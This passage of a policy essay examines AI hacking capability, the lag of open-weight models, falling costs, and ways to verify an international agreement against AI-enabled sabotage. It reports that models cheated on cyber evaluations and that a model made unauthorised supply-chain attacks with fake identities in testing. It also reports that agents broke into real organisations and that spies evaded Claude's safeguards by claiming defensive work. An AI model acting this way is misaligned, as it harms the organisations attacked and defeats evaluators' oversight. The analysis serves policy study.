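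Fewer test ranges include industrial equipment. AISI has one called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed there, but AISI cautioned against concluding that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers. The newer version was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

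This weakens the claim that AI can't handle industrial systems at all. But AISI describes both ranges as undefended, and a simulated plant contains only the behaviour its designers included, while a real plant can behave in ways an attacker doesn't expect, as happened in the TRITON case. Three successes in ten would also be a poor record in a working plant, where any of the seven failures might alert the engineers. AISI says it is developing ranges with active defences, which should give a better idea of how agents cope with opposition.

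A high score can also be misleading if the agent took a shortcut. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A real attacker could benefit from a shortcut through a company's network, but not from one that exists only because of how the test was set up.

In September AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, a finding about its restraint more than its skill. A supply-chain attack goes through a supplier the target trusts, as NotPetya did with the Ukrainian accounting program. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, independent evaluators saw Astra create fake identities and attempt simulated attacks of this kind against people who maintain open-source software.

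In 2026, AI agents being tested also broke into the systems of real organisations. As with NotPetya, this lack of control would mainly deter attackers who want a limited effect.

### How long the leaders stay ahead

States and large companies keep a capability to themselves only until a model that anyone can run has it too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general capability. For hacking alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

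AISI got both ends of its range by testing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on and can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill to get further or couldn't sustain a long plan.

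AISI warns against applying these figures beyond hacking and says they don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Kimi K3's results partly answered that question a few weeks later. The model finished the range about three months after AISI reported the first success by any model, but only once. Its average of 17 steps was close to Opus 4.6's 16, which put it about five months behind on that measure.

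The gap looks wider for writing new attack tools. UK AISI and CAISI gave several models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose. Kimi K3 managed none, although it made more partial progress than GLM-5.2. A group that relied on open-weight models in mid-2026 could therefore have automated much of an intrusion through known weaknesses, but would have had trouble making tools to break into well-maintained software.

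Safeguards are another difference between open and closed models. The July results for American models come from tests with the safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get versions that refuse much of this work. Some developers also restrict who can use their most cyber-capable models. Kimi K3's safeguards, by contrast, didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. When another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, AISI tried again a few times. The lag is therefore roughly how long a skilled but unapproved user has to wait for an equally capable model without effective restrictions, while a state with its own leading AI company doesn't have to wait.

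If the lag stays at several months, a treaty that relied on keeping hacking ability inside a few companies would have to be renegotiated more than once a year. But the lag could lengthen if companies stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models, or if the leading companies made another jump that others found hard to copy.

### The price of the same performance

The lag gives only part of the answer, because having the file doesn't make a model cheap to run at scale. Researchers at MIT FutureTech estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on a standard test falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch estimates a much steeper fall of about fiftyfold a year in the price per token for models of a given ability.

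Attackers pay by the token, so the price of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses to finish it. If a cheaper model uses ten times as many tokens, a fiftyfold fall in the price per token cuts the price of the task only fivefold. Zhu, who also writes about these trends, doubts that the price per task has fallen as much as the headline figures suggest.

AISI's prices partly support that doubt. A full 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. The cost fell by less than half in almost seven months, and at that rate it would fall roughly threefold in a year. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Those two models came out four months apart, so at that rate the cost would fall about fifteenfold in a year.

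DeepSeek V4-Pro's results make it hard to give a meaningful yearly rate. It solved such tasks for $0.28 each, where Opus 4.5 had cost $12.50 five months earlier. If that continued, prices would fall by a factor of about 9,000 in a year. But a DeepSeek run on the company network, which cost only $1.19, didn't get as far as older, more expensive models did. These are also advertised prices from competing companies, so they may reflect pricing strategy as much as computing costs. They are good evidence that simple hacking tasks have become very cheap, but much weaker evidence about long ones.

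Small differences between the estimates have large consequences over time. Suppose an operation needs $1 million of computation today. If the price falls by a factor of *r* every year, it will take log 100 ÷ log *r* years to fall a hundredfold, to $10,000.

| Yearly fall in price | Time from $1 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |
| 50 times | 1.2 years |

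RAND's scale caps the cost of an operation at $1 million for OC3, the level of a well-known criminal group, and at $10,000 for OC2, the level of one capable person. At any of these rates of price decline, a $1 million operation would cost $10,000 in about three years or less. This assumes that prices keep falling at the same rate and that somebody can already carry out the operation for $1 million. Nobody has publicly shown that a months-long sabotage campaign can be done for that amount.

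### The costs that don't fall as fast

Computation is only part of what an attack costs. Suppose the same operation also needs $500,000 for people, access and testing. When the cost of computation falls from $1 million to $10,000, the total falls by about two-thirds, from $1.5 million to $510,000. That is still 51 times the OC2 limit, and making computation free would save only another $10,000.

Some of these other costs will fall too, since AI agents already do much of the work of programmers and analysts. But cheaper tokens do little to reduce the cost of an insider at an isolated plant or of real equipment to practise on.

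An unreliable agent is far more useful to a group that will accept any victim than to one that needs a specific target. In AISI's range, a failed run can simply be repeated. At $85 a run, a model that succeeds six times in ten costs about $140 per success, and one that succeeds once in ten costs $850. An attacker who tries ten poorly defended companies, with a one-in-ten chance against each, has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Against one particular power station, the first failure may reveal the attacker and lead the owner to close the route.

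### Novices in a laboratory

The calculation also leaves out whether the person in charge can use what the AI provides. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested this in biology, with 153 novices doing practical laboratory work. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group.

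The result is evidence that good advice doesn't always lead to practical skill. A model can explain a procedure correctly to someone who then contaminates the sample or doesn't notice that an early step has failed. Aum Shinrikyo had the same trouble despite having trained scientists and a great deal of money.

However, the trial can't rule out that AI helped. If the groups were about the same size, the percentages correspond to roughly four people succeeding in one group and five in the other, so one or two more successes would have reversed the order. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026, and the participants were novices. A trained technician might get more help from the same models, because they would know which questions to ask and could tell when something had gone wrong.

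Like Aum's failures, the trial is a better guide to sabotage that destroys machinery than to sabotage that destroys data. An agent attacking a network runs the commands itself, reads the error messages and tries again, so its operator needs less practical skill.

### Defenders with the same tools

The models that find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's owners. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for mistakes in a test copy of their research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. This is modest evidence, since AISI has unusually capable engineers, but it comes from a system that people use.

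Tests of attacking skill have also produced fixes for weaknesses that an attacker might otherwise have found first. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and propose repairs, then passed the findings to the software's maintainers. Irregular is reporting the flaws that Astra found in its tests, including a serious one in a widely used database.

Open-weight models help defenders too, because an organisation can run one without sending its data to another company. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A rule that kept such models from criminals would also keep them from some of the organisations those criminals target.

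AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before everyone else has a similar tool. How much this helps depends on how quickly the flaws can be fixed. A company that controls its own software can fix a flaw in days, but suppliers of industrial control systems take an average of 150 days. If the lag is four months, an open-weight model able to find the same flaw would arrive about a month before the average repair. If it is seven months, operators would have about two months to install the repair, but their plants may be able to stop for maintenance only once a year.

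## Verification if only states are the threat

If only states could carry out sophisticated sabotage, the falling price of AI hacking would matter less to inspectors, because most people who could afford a capable model still couldn't do serious damage with it. But inspectors would have to watch governments, which are better able to cheat than anyone else.

Suppose the United States and China agree not to use large computer clusters to train or run highly autonomous cyber-capable agents for sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier could check rules on large-scale AI, which the paper defines as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. Work on that scale is hard to overlook, and it depends on chips that very few companies can make.

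The small number of parties also helps. The United States and China could settle most of the terms between them, but other countries with many chips would have to cooperate. Otherwise, either party could rent computing power abroad. Governments also have reason to fear being caught cheating, since a rival can respond by imposing sanctions, restricting exports or abandoning its own promises.

Even so, nobody can verify such an agreement today. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could verify rules on what data centres compute when they wrote, but that about five years of serious work could make it possible.

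### What a state can do that a company can't

Some proposals rely on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each of these devices is a small processor that checks what an AI chip is doing, inside an enclosure that either shows signs of tampering or permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) series on these devices compares a company that wants to evade domestic regulation with a state that wants to evade a treaty.

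A company would have to confine the plot to a few trusted employees, because anyone else might report it. The company could tamper with a small number of devices and tell inspectors it had lost them. Larger conspiracies do happen (dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig emissions tests), but they are risky.

To defeat verification, a state could assign hundreds of specialists whose ordinary work is secret. The state might also help design or manufacture the verification equipment, and could then build in a weakness that only its own experts knew how to exploit. If it later decided to break the treaty openly, it could put thousands of people to work disabling the devices. A device good enough for regulating companies may therefore be inadequate for a treaty.

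Petrie and Aarne also consider the opposite danger, that the verifier tampers with the equipment. A hidden backdoor could shut down the prover's chips on command, or introduce occasional errors that spoil its research without revealing an attack, much as Stuxnet did with centrifuges. A government that signed an agreement against sabotage would have good reason to worry about letting a rival's devices into its data centres.

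Both sides could reduce the danger by agreeing on simple, published designs and taking apart a random selection of the devices. They could also jointly make the devices in older chip factories, since a device that only records traffic or measures power doesn't need to be as advanced as the AI chip beside it.

### Declaring data centres and counting chips

Each government would first declare its large clusters and their uses. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites and compare them with the declaration. It is much harder for a government to show that it has no undeclared sites.

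The locations are sensitive because an enemy could use them to choose targets. That needn't rule out declarations, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. But armed forces may refuse to reveal where all their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors could check these and fit them with monitors before the owner moved them somewhere secret.

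The verifier would also track chips from the factory to their destruction by checking the location and owner of a random sample. This works better for chips than for software, because a chip can't be in two places at once and factories make a limited number. Accounting for more chips leaves fewer for a hidden cluster.

Small errors in counting chips would still matter. Suppose factories have made two million high-end chips and the verifier can account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 20,000 would be enough for several clusters of the size Baker and colleagues want to monitor, though some may have broken or been lost before anyone kept records. The verifier would also have to consider secret factories and consumer graphics cards, the best of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

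### Recording what the chips did

Even with an honest account of where the chips are, the verifier doesn't know what they are being used for. A state could use the same cluster to design medicines one week and train a hacking agent the next.

One solution is to have the chips record their own work. Many already have secure boot, which is meant to stop them from starting with unapproved software, and approved software could sign a record of every job. The record would be very detailed, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had passed a demanding certification, and a state could mount a much stronger attack. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million flawed chips would cost $120 billion.

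New chips with stronger protection would also take time to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in verification hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the leading edge of AI development. Equipment that inspectors can add to existing chips could be ready sooner.

Power meters are the simplest such equipment. If a cluster draws more electricity than its declared work requires, or finishes that work more slowly than expected, it may also be doing something else. These estimates are imprecise, so a small undeclared job could fit within the margin of error.

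Devices on the network can collect much better evidence without showing the verifier any secrets. The process could work as follows:

1. A network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. It converts each block of traffic into a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover stores the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the matching data. The prover can't substitute something innocent, because its hash would be different.
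4. The prover enters the data into a secure facility, where computers repeat the calculation and test whether it broke a rule. Only the result leaves the building.

Harack and colleagues propose doing the last step in a neutral data centre that both parties would build and guard. Neither party would have to trust the other's computers, because each could bring its own and compare the answers. The machines that repeat a calculation needn't be given the result the prover claimed, so a rigged machine couldn't simply copy it. Both parties would still need to inspect a few simple parts, such as the glass splitters that duplicate the light in a fibre-optic cable.

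Several engineering problems would remain. AI chips can give slightly different results for the same request depending on which other requests they process with it, so the prover would have to record how it grouped requests. The most thorough taps need access to traffic between individual chips, which would require redesigning some of the surrounding hardware. A prover might also smuggle data past the taps by radio or through the power lines.

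### Auditing a random sample

No verifier could repeat everything a large data centre does, but it may not have to. A covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects not to be caught, will comply when

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* is the cost of exposure and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. If exposure would cost a government five times what it hopes to gain, a detection probability above 20 per cent is enough.

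Random audits can achieve this for large violations. Suppose the verifier audits a fraction *f* of all workloads, meaning separate computing jobs, and the prover runs *k* illicit ones. Each illicit workload escapes with probability 1 − *f*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Illicit workloads | Chance of detection if the verifier audits 0.1% | Chance of detection if the verifier audits 1% |
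|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99% |
| 5,000 | 99% | More than 99% |

Auditing one workload in a thousand would probably reveal a campaign of 1,000 illicit workloads and would almost certainly reveal one of 5,000, but it would miss a campaign of ten 99 per cent of the time. For a 63 per cent chance of catching the campaign of ten, the verifier would have to audit about 9.5 per cent of all workloads, 95 times as many.

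This helps when a prover splits a large training run into many small jobs. If auditors can recognise any one of the pieces, splitting gives them more chances to find the run, though the pieces may be harder to recognise than the whole.

Percentages can also mislead when data centres are very large. If the verifier checks 3,000 random workloads and finds no violation, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.1 per cent were illicit. That holds whether the data centre ran a million workloads or a billion, but 0.1 per cent is a thousand workloads in the first case and a million in the second.

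The calculation depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the samples are independent, which fails if the prover can predict which workloads the verifier will choose or can keep illicit work off the machines the verifier checks. The second is that auditors recognise every violation they examine. If they recognise only one in ten, an audit of 0.1 per cent is only as effective as one of 0.01 per cent, and the chance of catching 1,000 illicit workloads falls from 63 to about 10 per cent.

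An auditor can measure how much computation a training run used, but may find it harder to recognize work on sabotage. A program that searches a power company's software for flaws could belong to an attacker or to the company itself. The spies who misused Claude in 2025 told it they were doing defensive tests, and a government could tell auditors the same thing. Better AI might also help a government disguise its work.

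How much it matters that small campaigns escape detection depends on what they can achieve. If each illicit workload added the same small amount to the prover's gain, ten of them would rarely be worth the risk, even at a 1 per cent chance of detection. But damage from sabotage needn't grow in proportion to computation. If ten workloads could black out a city, the expected gain could easily exceed the expected loss from being caught.

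False alarms complicate the deterrence calculation further. A hash may fail to match because of a faulty chip or a mistake in the auditing software. Suppose the verifier audits 10,000 workloads a day and one audit in 10,000 gives a false alarm. It would have to investigate about one false alarm a day. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, but accepting every excuse would do little to deter cheats.

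Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, and eventually require the prover to pause the cluster or accept a partial penalty. That seems sensible, but each stage takes time, and a state that needs only a few more weeks could use that time to finish.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Audits are useless against a data centre that the verifier doesn't know exists. Baker and colleagues compare a verification regime to a chain with a weak link, because a rational cheat will choose the violation the verifier is least likely to detect. If the chance of detection is 99 per cent in declared data centres and 20 per cent in hidden ones, the overall chance is close to 20 per cent, and more audits of declared data centres wouldn't raise it.

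Satellites can spot large buildings and waste heat, and records from suppliers of cooling and power equipment may reveal a site that a government didn't declare. Inspectors could then ask to visit. They could also examine declared data centres during construction to check that the plans don't omit a room, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. But the government controls its territory and can delay a visit. It could also put a cluster underground or underwater, or spread the chips over many ordinary buildings.

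However, the people who build such a place may talk about it. The published list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, and the list for Google's first Gemini models has 1,254. These lists probably leave out many construction and maintenance workers who could also notice a violation.

A formal whistleblower programme could let employees see some of what their employer had told the verifier, and they would know if it was false. Regular private meetings between staff and inspectors would make it harder for a government to identify whoever reported a problem. Inspectors could also interview employees who did not intend to reveal anything and look for inconsistencies. These methods need little new technology, so the parties could start using them well before the hardware was ready.

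They would probably work less well as AI took over more of the engineering. A sabotage programme that once needed hundreds of programmers might need twenty, and a government could choose those twenty for their loyalty and watch them closely.

National intelligence agencies would look for violations whether or not the prover cooperated. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. A small country might not have a strong intelligence agency, but it could reasonably expect the United States and China to look hard for each other's violations.

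Baker and colleagues combine all this into six layers of verification: chip features, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, so a cheating government would have to defeat all six. For example, a government that wanted to tamper with chips unnoticed would have to find people willing to do it and keep quiet.

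The layers are not completely independent, though. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and spies each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation. If they were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But an effective secret police could frighten witnesses, coach the people inspectors interview and catch foreign spies. In the worst case, whatever defeated one method would defeat all three, and they would miss the violation half the time.

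### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows how long a state can hide a serious violation. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons work, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

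In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The American government suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

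This is discouraging for anyone who hopes large conspiracies will leak. If each of 10,000 employees had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the programme in a given year, someone would almost certainly have exposed it in the first year. Instead it stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. Many employees knew only their own part of the work, and all of them had reason to fear the state.

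Exposure also harmed Moscow less than a simple model of deterrence would predict. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Soviet leaders, partly because they didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev while other negotiations were going well. A government that expects its rivals to keep quiet for such reasons will worry less about being caught.

But the convention had no inspectors and no audits, so the case is evidence of what spies and defectors can do without either. A large AI cluster is also easier to identify than a biological weapons plant, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a weapon can also make vaccines or beer. Inspectors who entered an AI cluster would still have to work out what it was computing.

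### What inspection costs the inspected

Access that reassures a verifier can also help an enemy plan an attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because sometimes no level of access is both enough to reveal cheating and safe for the prover. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security services to attack his regime.

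*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this problem to AI. It warns that inspection discloses secrets, that better monitoring enables better spying, and that how much proof is enough is a political decision. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers a treaty under which the United States and China would have to declare any very large training run in advance. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips a cluster has, how they connect and how busy they are. The monitor could then learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. This is particularly awkward in an agreement about sabotage, because knowing the bottlenecks would help a saboteur choose targets.

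The prover could reveal less by sending the verifier only hashes and test results, but Daley warns that a long series of even brief reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. An intelligence agency could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. It could also store them until it had better AI to analyse them, so the prover has to guess what a future system might infer from today's data.

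How much doubt a government should accept is also a political judgment, which no instrument can make. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev made such a judgment when he offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington made another when it asked for seven. The negotiators never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

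Opponents of an agreement can exploit real technical doubts. Daley's example, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is testing in large underground cavities, which muffle the explosion. The method was real, but digging the cavity and hiding the work would have been difficult. Opponents of a test ban stressed how well the method might work, while supporters pointed to these difficulties. The same could easily happen with AI audits. The formula gives a 63 per cent chance of catching 1,000 illicit workloads, but the US Senate would still have to judge whether that is enough.

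Fear of spying and doubt about compliance can make each other worse. A prover that fears spying allows less access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents in the other country then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. So a better monitoring system could make agreement harder if it were also more useful for spying.

Daley suggests letting the inspected party check exactly what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The hash-based design is an attempt at this, but he says it is conjecture whether any such system would hold up against a state. He also wants both countries to test the equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did similar work for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

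He assumes that both governments want warning of what the other is doing. But a country that expected a small lead in AI to become a permanent advantage would have little reason to give its rival that warning, however well the monitors protected its secrets.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If governments can't agree on inspections, they might restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert attacks on a training run, then target the power supply or cooling system, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing ahead.

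The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The idea suits a world where only states are a threat, because there are few possible rivals and their data centres are hard to hide or move. It also requires much less cooperation than a treaty, though each side would still need good intelligence about the other's projects.

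Cyberweapons are poorly suited to this sort of threat because they depend on secrecy. A government can parade a missile without making it less dangerous. But if it reveals the software flaw it would use against a data centre, the owner will fix the flaw. If it doesn't, the owner may not believe the threat. Nitro Zeus, the secret American plan to damage Iranian infrastructure, couldn't have deterred Iran unless Iran knew about it.

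A state could instead rely on its general reputation, since everyone knows that the United States and China have skilled hackers. But a reputation doesn't guarantee that an attack will be ready when a government needs it, because a routine update may remove the access the attack depends on. An airstrike is a more reliable threat but much more dangerous to carry out against a nuclear power.

Covert sabotage can also fail as a warning. The victim may blame a ruined training run on its own engineers and see no reason to stop whatever provoked the attack, or it may blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. And a government can't easily promise not to use AI for sabotage while relying on the threat of sabotage to restrain its rival. The two sides would have to decide whether their agreement banned attacks on AI projects or relied on them for enforcement.

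### The small deployments that remain

The methods that work best against states all rely on scale. Chip accounting, power meters, random audits and whistleblowers become more effective as a violation involves more chips, workloads or people. A state that trained a hacking agent on a declared cluster might face a real risk of exposure, but it could later run a few copies of the agent somewhere else.

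A few copies of an AI system may be enough for some attacks. A real campaign would cost more than the $85 runs on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, but it might still need far less computing power than large-scale AI, which is defined as using thousands of chips for several months.

Baker and colleagues accept this limit partly because monitoring small amounts of computing would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and home computers. But they admit it isn't clear that a leading model has to run at scale to be dangerous. Of their six layers, they think only chip features and network taps might detect small uses of such a model. Even those would work only if every copy of the model stayed encrypted on monitored chips, which is impossible once someone has stolen it or its developer has published it.

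## Verification if small groups are a threat too

A treaty between governments would not bind criminal gangs or terrorist cells, which rarely own a data centre that inspectors could visit. Some attacks need only a few copies of a model, and the verification methods that work against states would not detect so few.

Small groups also have less to fear from exposure than governments do. A gang loses little from being exposed if its own government leaves it alone, and a terrorist group may want everyone to know it carried out an attack. In the formula for deterring a covert adversary, the loss from exposure would then be close to zero or even negative, so even certain detection wouldn't deter the group.

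Governments can, however, promise to control the people on their own territory. Verifiers would then check whether each government keeps that promise, though compliance is harder to observe than a data centre.

### What a government owes for private attackers

International law doesn't usually treat a private person's attack as an act of the state. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, such an attack counts as the state's if the government directed or controlled the attacker, or later adopted the attack as its own. Governments have a separate duty not to knowingly let people use their territory to harm other states.

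The International Court of Justice applied this duty in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. This precedent could help a government that can trace a cyberattack to a country but no further.

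But a government may not know that someone in a rented flat is running a hacking agent, whereas a coastguard can see people laying mines. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states shouldn't knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts online. Because the norm covers only what a state knowingly allows, a government can comply by not looking. A treaty on AI could require governments to look, for example by licensing certain services or by investigating foreign complaints within a fixed time.

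That would still be a duty to try, since no government can guarantee success. Inspectors couldn't judge compliance by counting attacks, because an attack might start in a country that enforces every rule, while a negligent country might by luck go years without one. They would have to examine laws, budgets, investigations and prosecutions, and a government that wanted to protect criminals it found useful could still produce many documents to show them.

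It can also be hard to tell whether a government can't act or won't. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, a ransomware gang, after American requests. An American official said one of those arrested was behind the attack on Colonial Pipeline. The arrests suggest Moscow could have acted earlier. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and cooperation on such cases soon broke down. A promise to police private attackers may be least reliable when relations are bad, which is when a victim most needs it.

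### How similar duties have worked

The closest precedent is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. It binds every UN member, including countries that never joined the weapons treaties. According to the UN's summary, states must not help private groups develop, acquire, transport or use these weapons, and must set up domestic controls to prevent their spread.

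By 2026, 185 states had sent in a first report on what they had done, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), and the United Nations counts only eight that haven't. But each report is a government's own account of itself. Experts use the reports to fill in a table for each country, and according to the United Nations' *1540 Matrices*, these tables are for arranging assistance, not for measuring compliance. A government can therefore take part for two decades without anyone officially judging whether its controls work.

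In March 2026 the committee that oversees the resolution had no chair, because Council members were still negotiating who would get which post, and only six of its nine experts were in place. According to Security Council Report, Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants them to have more freedom. A similar body for AI would depend on the same governments.

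No terrorist group had used a nuclear weapon before the resolution passed in 2004, so the absence of such an attack since then is only weak evidence that the resolution works.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by requiring each party to write the ban into its own criminal law, so that police can arrest someone who makes a chemical weapon in a garage. The OPCW (2025), which oversees the convention, reported that 166 of the 193 parties had passed such laws, but only 130 had laws covering all the "initial measures", a basic minimum. Four years earlier, the OPCW (2021) counted 158 and 118. If the number of parties with all the initial measures keeps rising by three a year, it will take another 21 years to reach all 193.

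Even the full set of initial measures leaves out a lot. In a statement to the parties published by the OPCW (2025), campaigners asked for further laws on imports, exports, chemical security and research with possible military uses. Governments also need to be able to enforce their laws, and the OPCW (2026) offers them help with investigating and prosecuting private offenders. But a government cannot enforce its laws in territory it no longer controls. Islamic State used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria, although both countries belonged to the convention.

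Nuclear safeguards have worked better, at least against private groups. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks governments, but its method would also reveal a large theft by anyone else. Each facility lists its nuclear material by type, quantity and location, and inspectors compare the list with what they find. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it, but no private group is known to have obtained enough material for a bomb.

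In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses whether 24 of the agency's tools would work for AI. She considers an inventory of data centre hardware sound in principle but rates its feasibility as low, because no international body has the power to demand one. Models present a deeper problem because copying one leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would with missing uranium.

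Krawec is more hopeful about a public database modelled on one the agency uses. The agency's software collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Researchers could build a version for AI without any government's permission. It would show which models developers had published and something about where chips were going, but very little about who was using either.

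### Controls between the developer and the attacker

A government wanting to control small attackers could act at several points, starting with the model file. Only a few companies hold leading models, so inspectors could visit all of them, review who has access and hire hackers to test the defences. They could use RAND's scale to set a standard, such as security that keeps out an OC4 operation. These measures wouldn't help with a copy that someone had already stolen, or with a model whose developer chose to publish it.

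A government could regulate the release of open-weight models by requiring developers to test a model's hacking ability first and forbidding them to publish it above some level. Violations would be easy to detect, because publishing is a public act. But a ban in one country does little if a developer in another can publish an equally good model. Chan worries about "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive system in either the United States or China, and suggests that the two countries agree on common guidelines. Release rules also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and they would take useful tools away from defenders.

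Developers can also limit their strongest models to approved users. In 2026, Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. The companies then know who has the most dangerous version and can monitor how they use it. But attackers may not need that version to break into a neglected network, and the limits are voluntary, so the companies could drop them. A regional hospital with one IT worker may also be less likely to be approved than a large security firm.

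Attackers who run their own copy of a model still need chips, which they may rent from a cloud provider. A know-your-customer rule would require the provider to identify the renter. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers of American providers in January 2024. These checks reveal a name, a method of payment and the amount of computing, but they miss people who own their chips, use a front company, or steal an account, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did. A small attack would also look like a start-up's ordinary business.

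Experience in banking suggests that identity checks would have modest results. Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, yet the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of laundered criminal money. The checks probably deter some people, whom that figure doesn't count, but determined criminals find ways around them.

A company that closes an attacker's account could report the misuse to its competitors and the authorities, so that the attacker couldn't simply move to another service. Anthropic and Google already publish some cases voluntarily. But a company can report only what it notices, and it may prefer to keep an embarrassing case quiet. Qi Haotian, in the exchange that Chan opened, points to public health as a partial model because laboratories, companies and governments in that field share early warnings through professional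 networks. He also notes that many developing countries lack the staff to enforce rules on AI, so they would need help before anyone could reasonably inspect them.

Biological sabotage can be controlled at an extra point, because someone who designs a dangerous organism on a computer still has to make it. DNA manufacturers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to Chan's exchange, recommends screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools. The screening needs improvement, since 36 of 38 companies filled disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus in a 2023 test by Rey Edison and colleagues at MIT. Sabotage through computer networks has no equivalent step, because the attacker doesn't need to order anything physical.

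### What happens when a developer publishes the model

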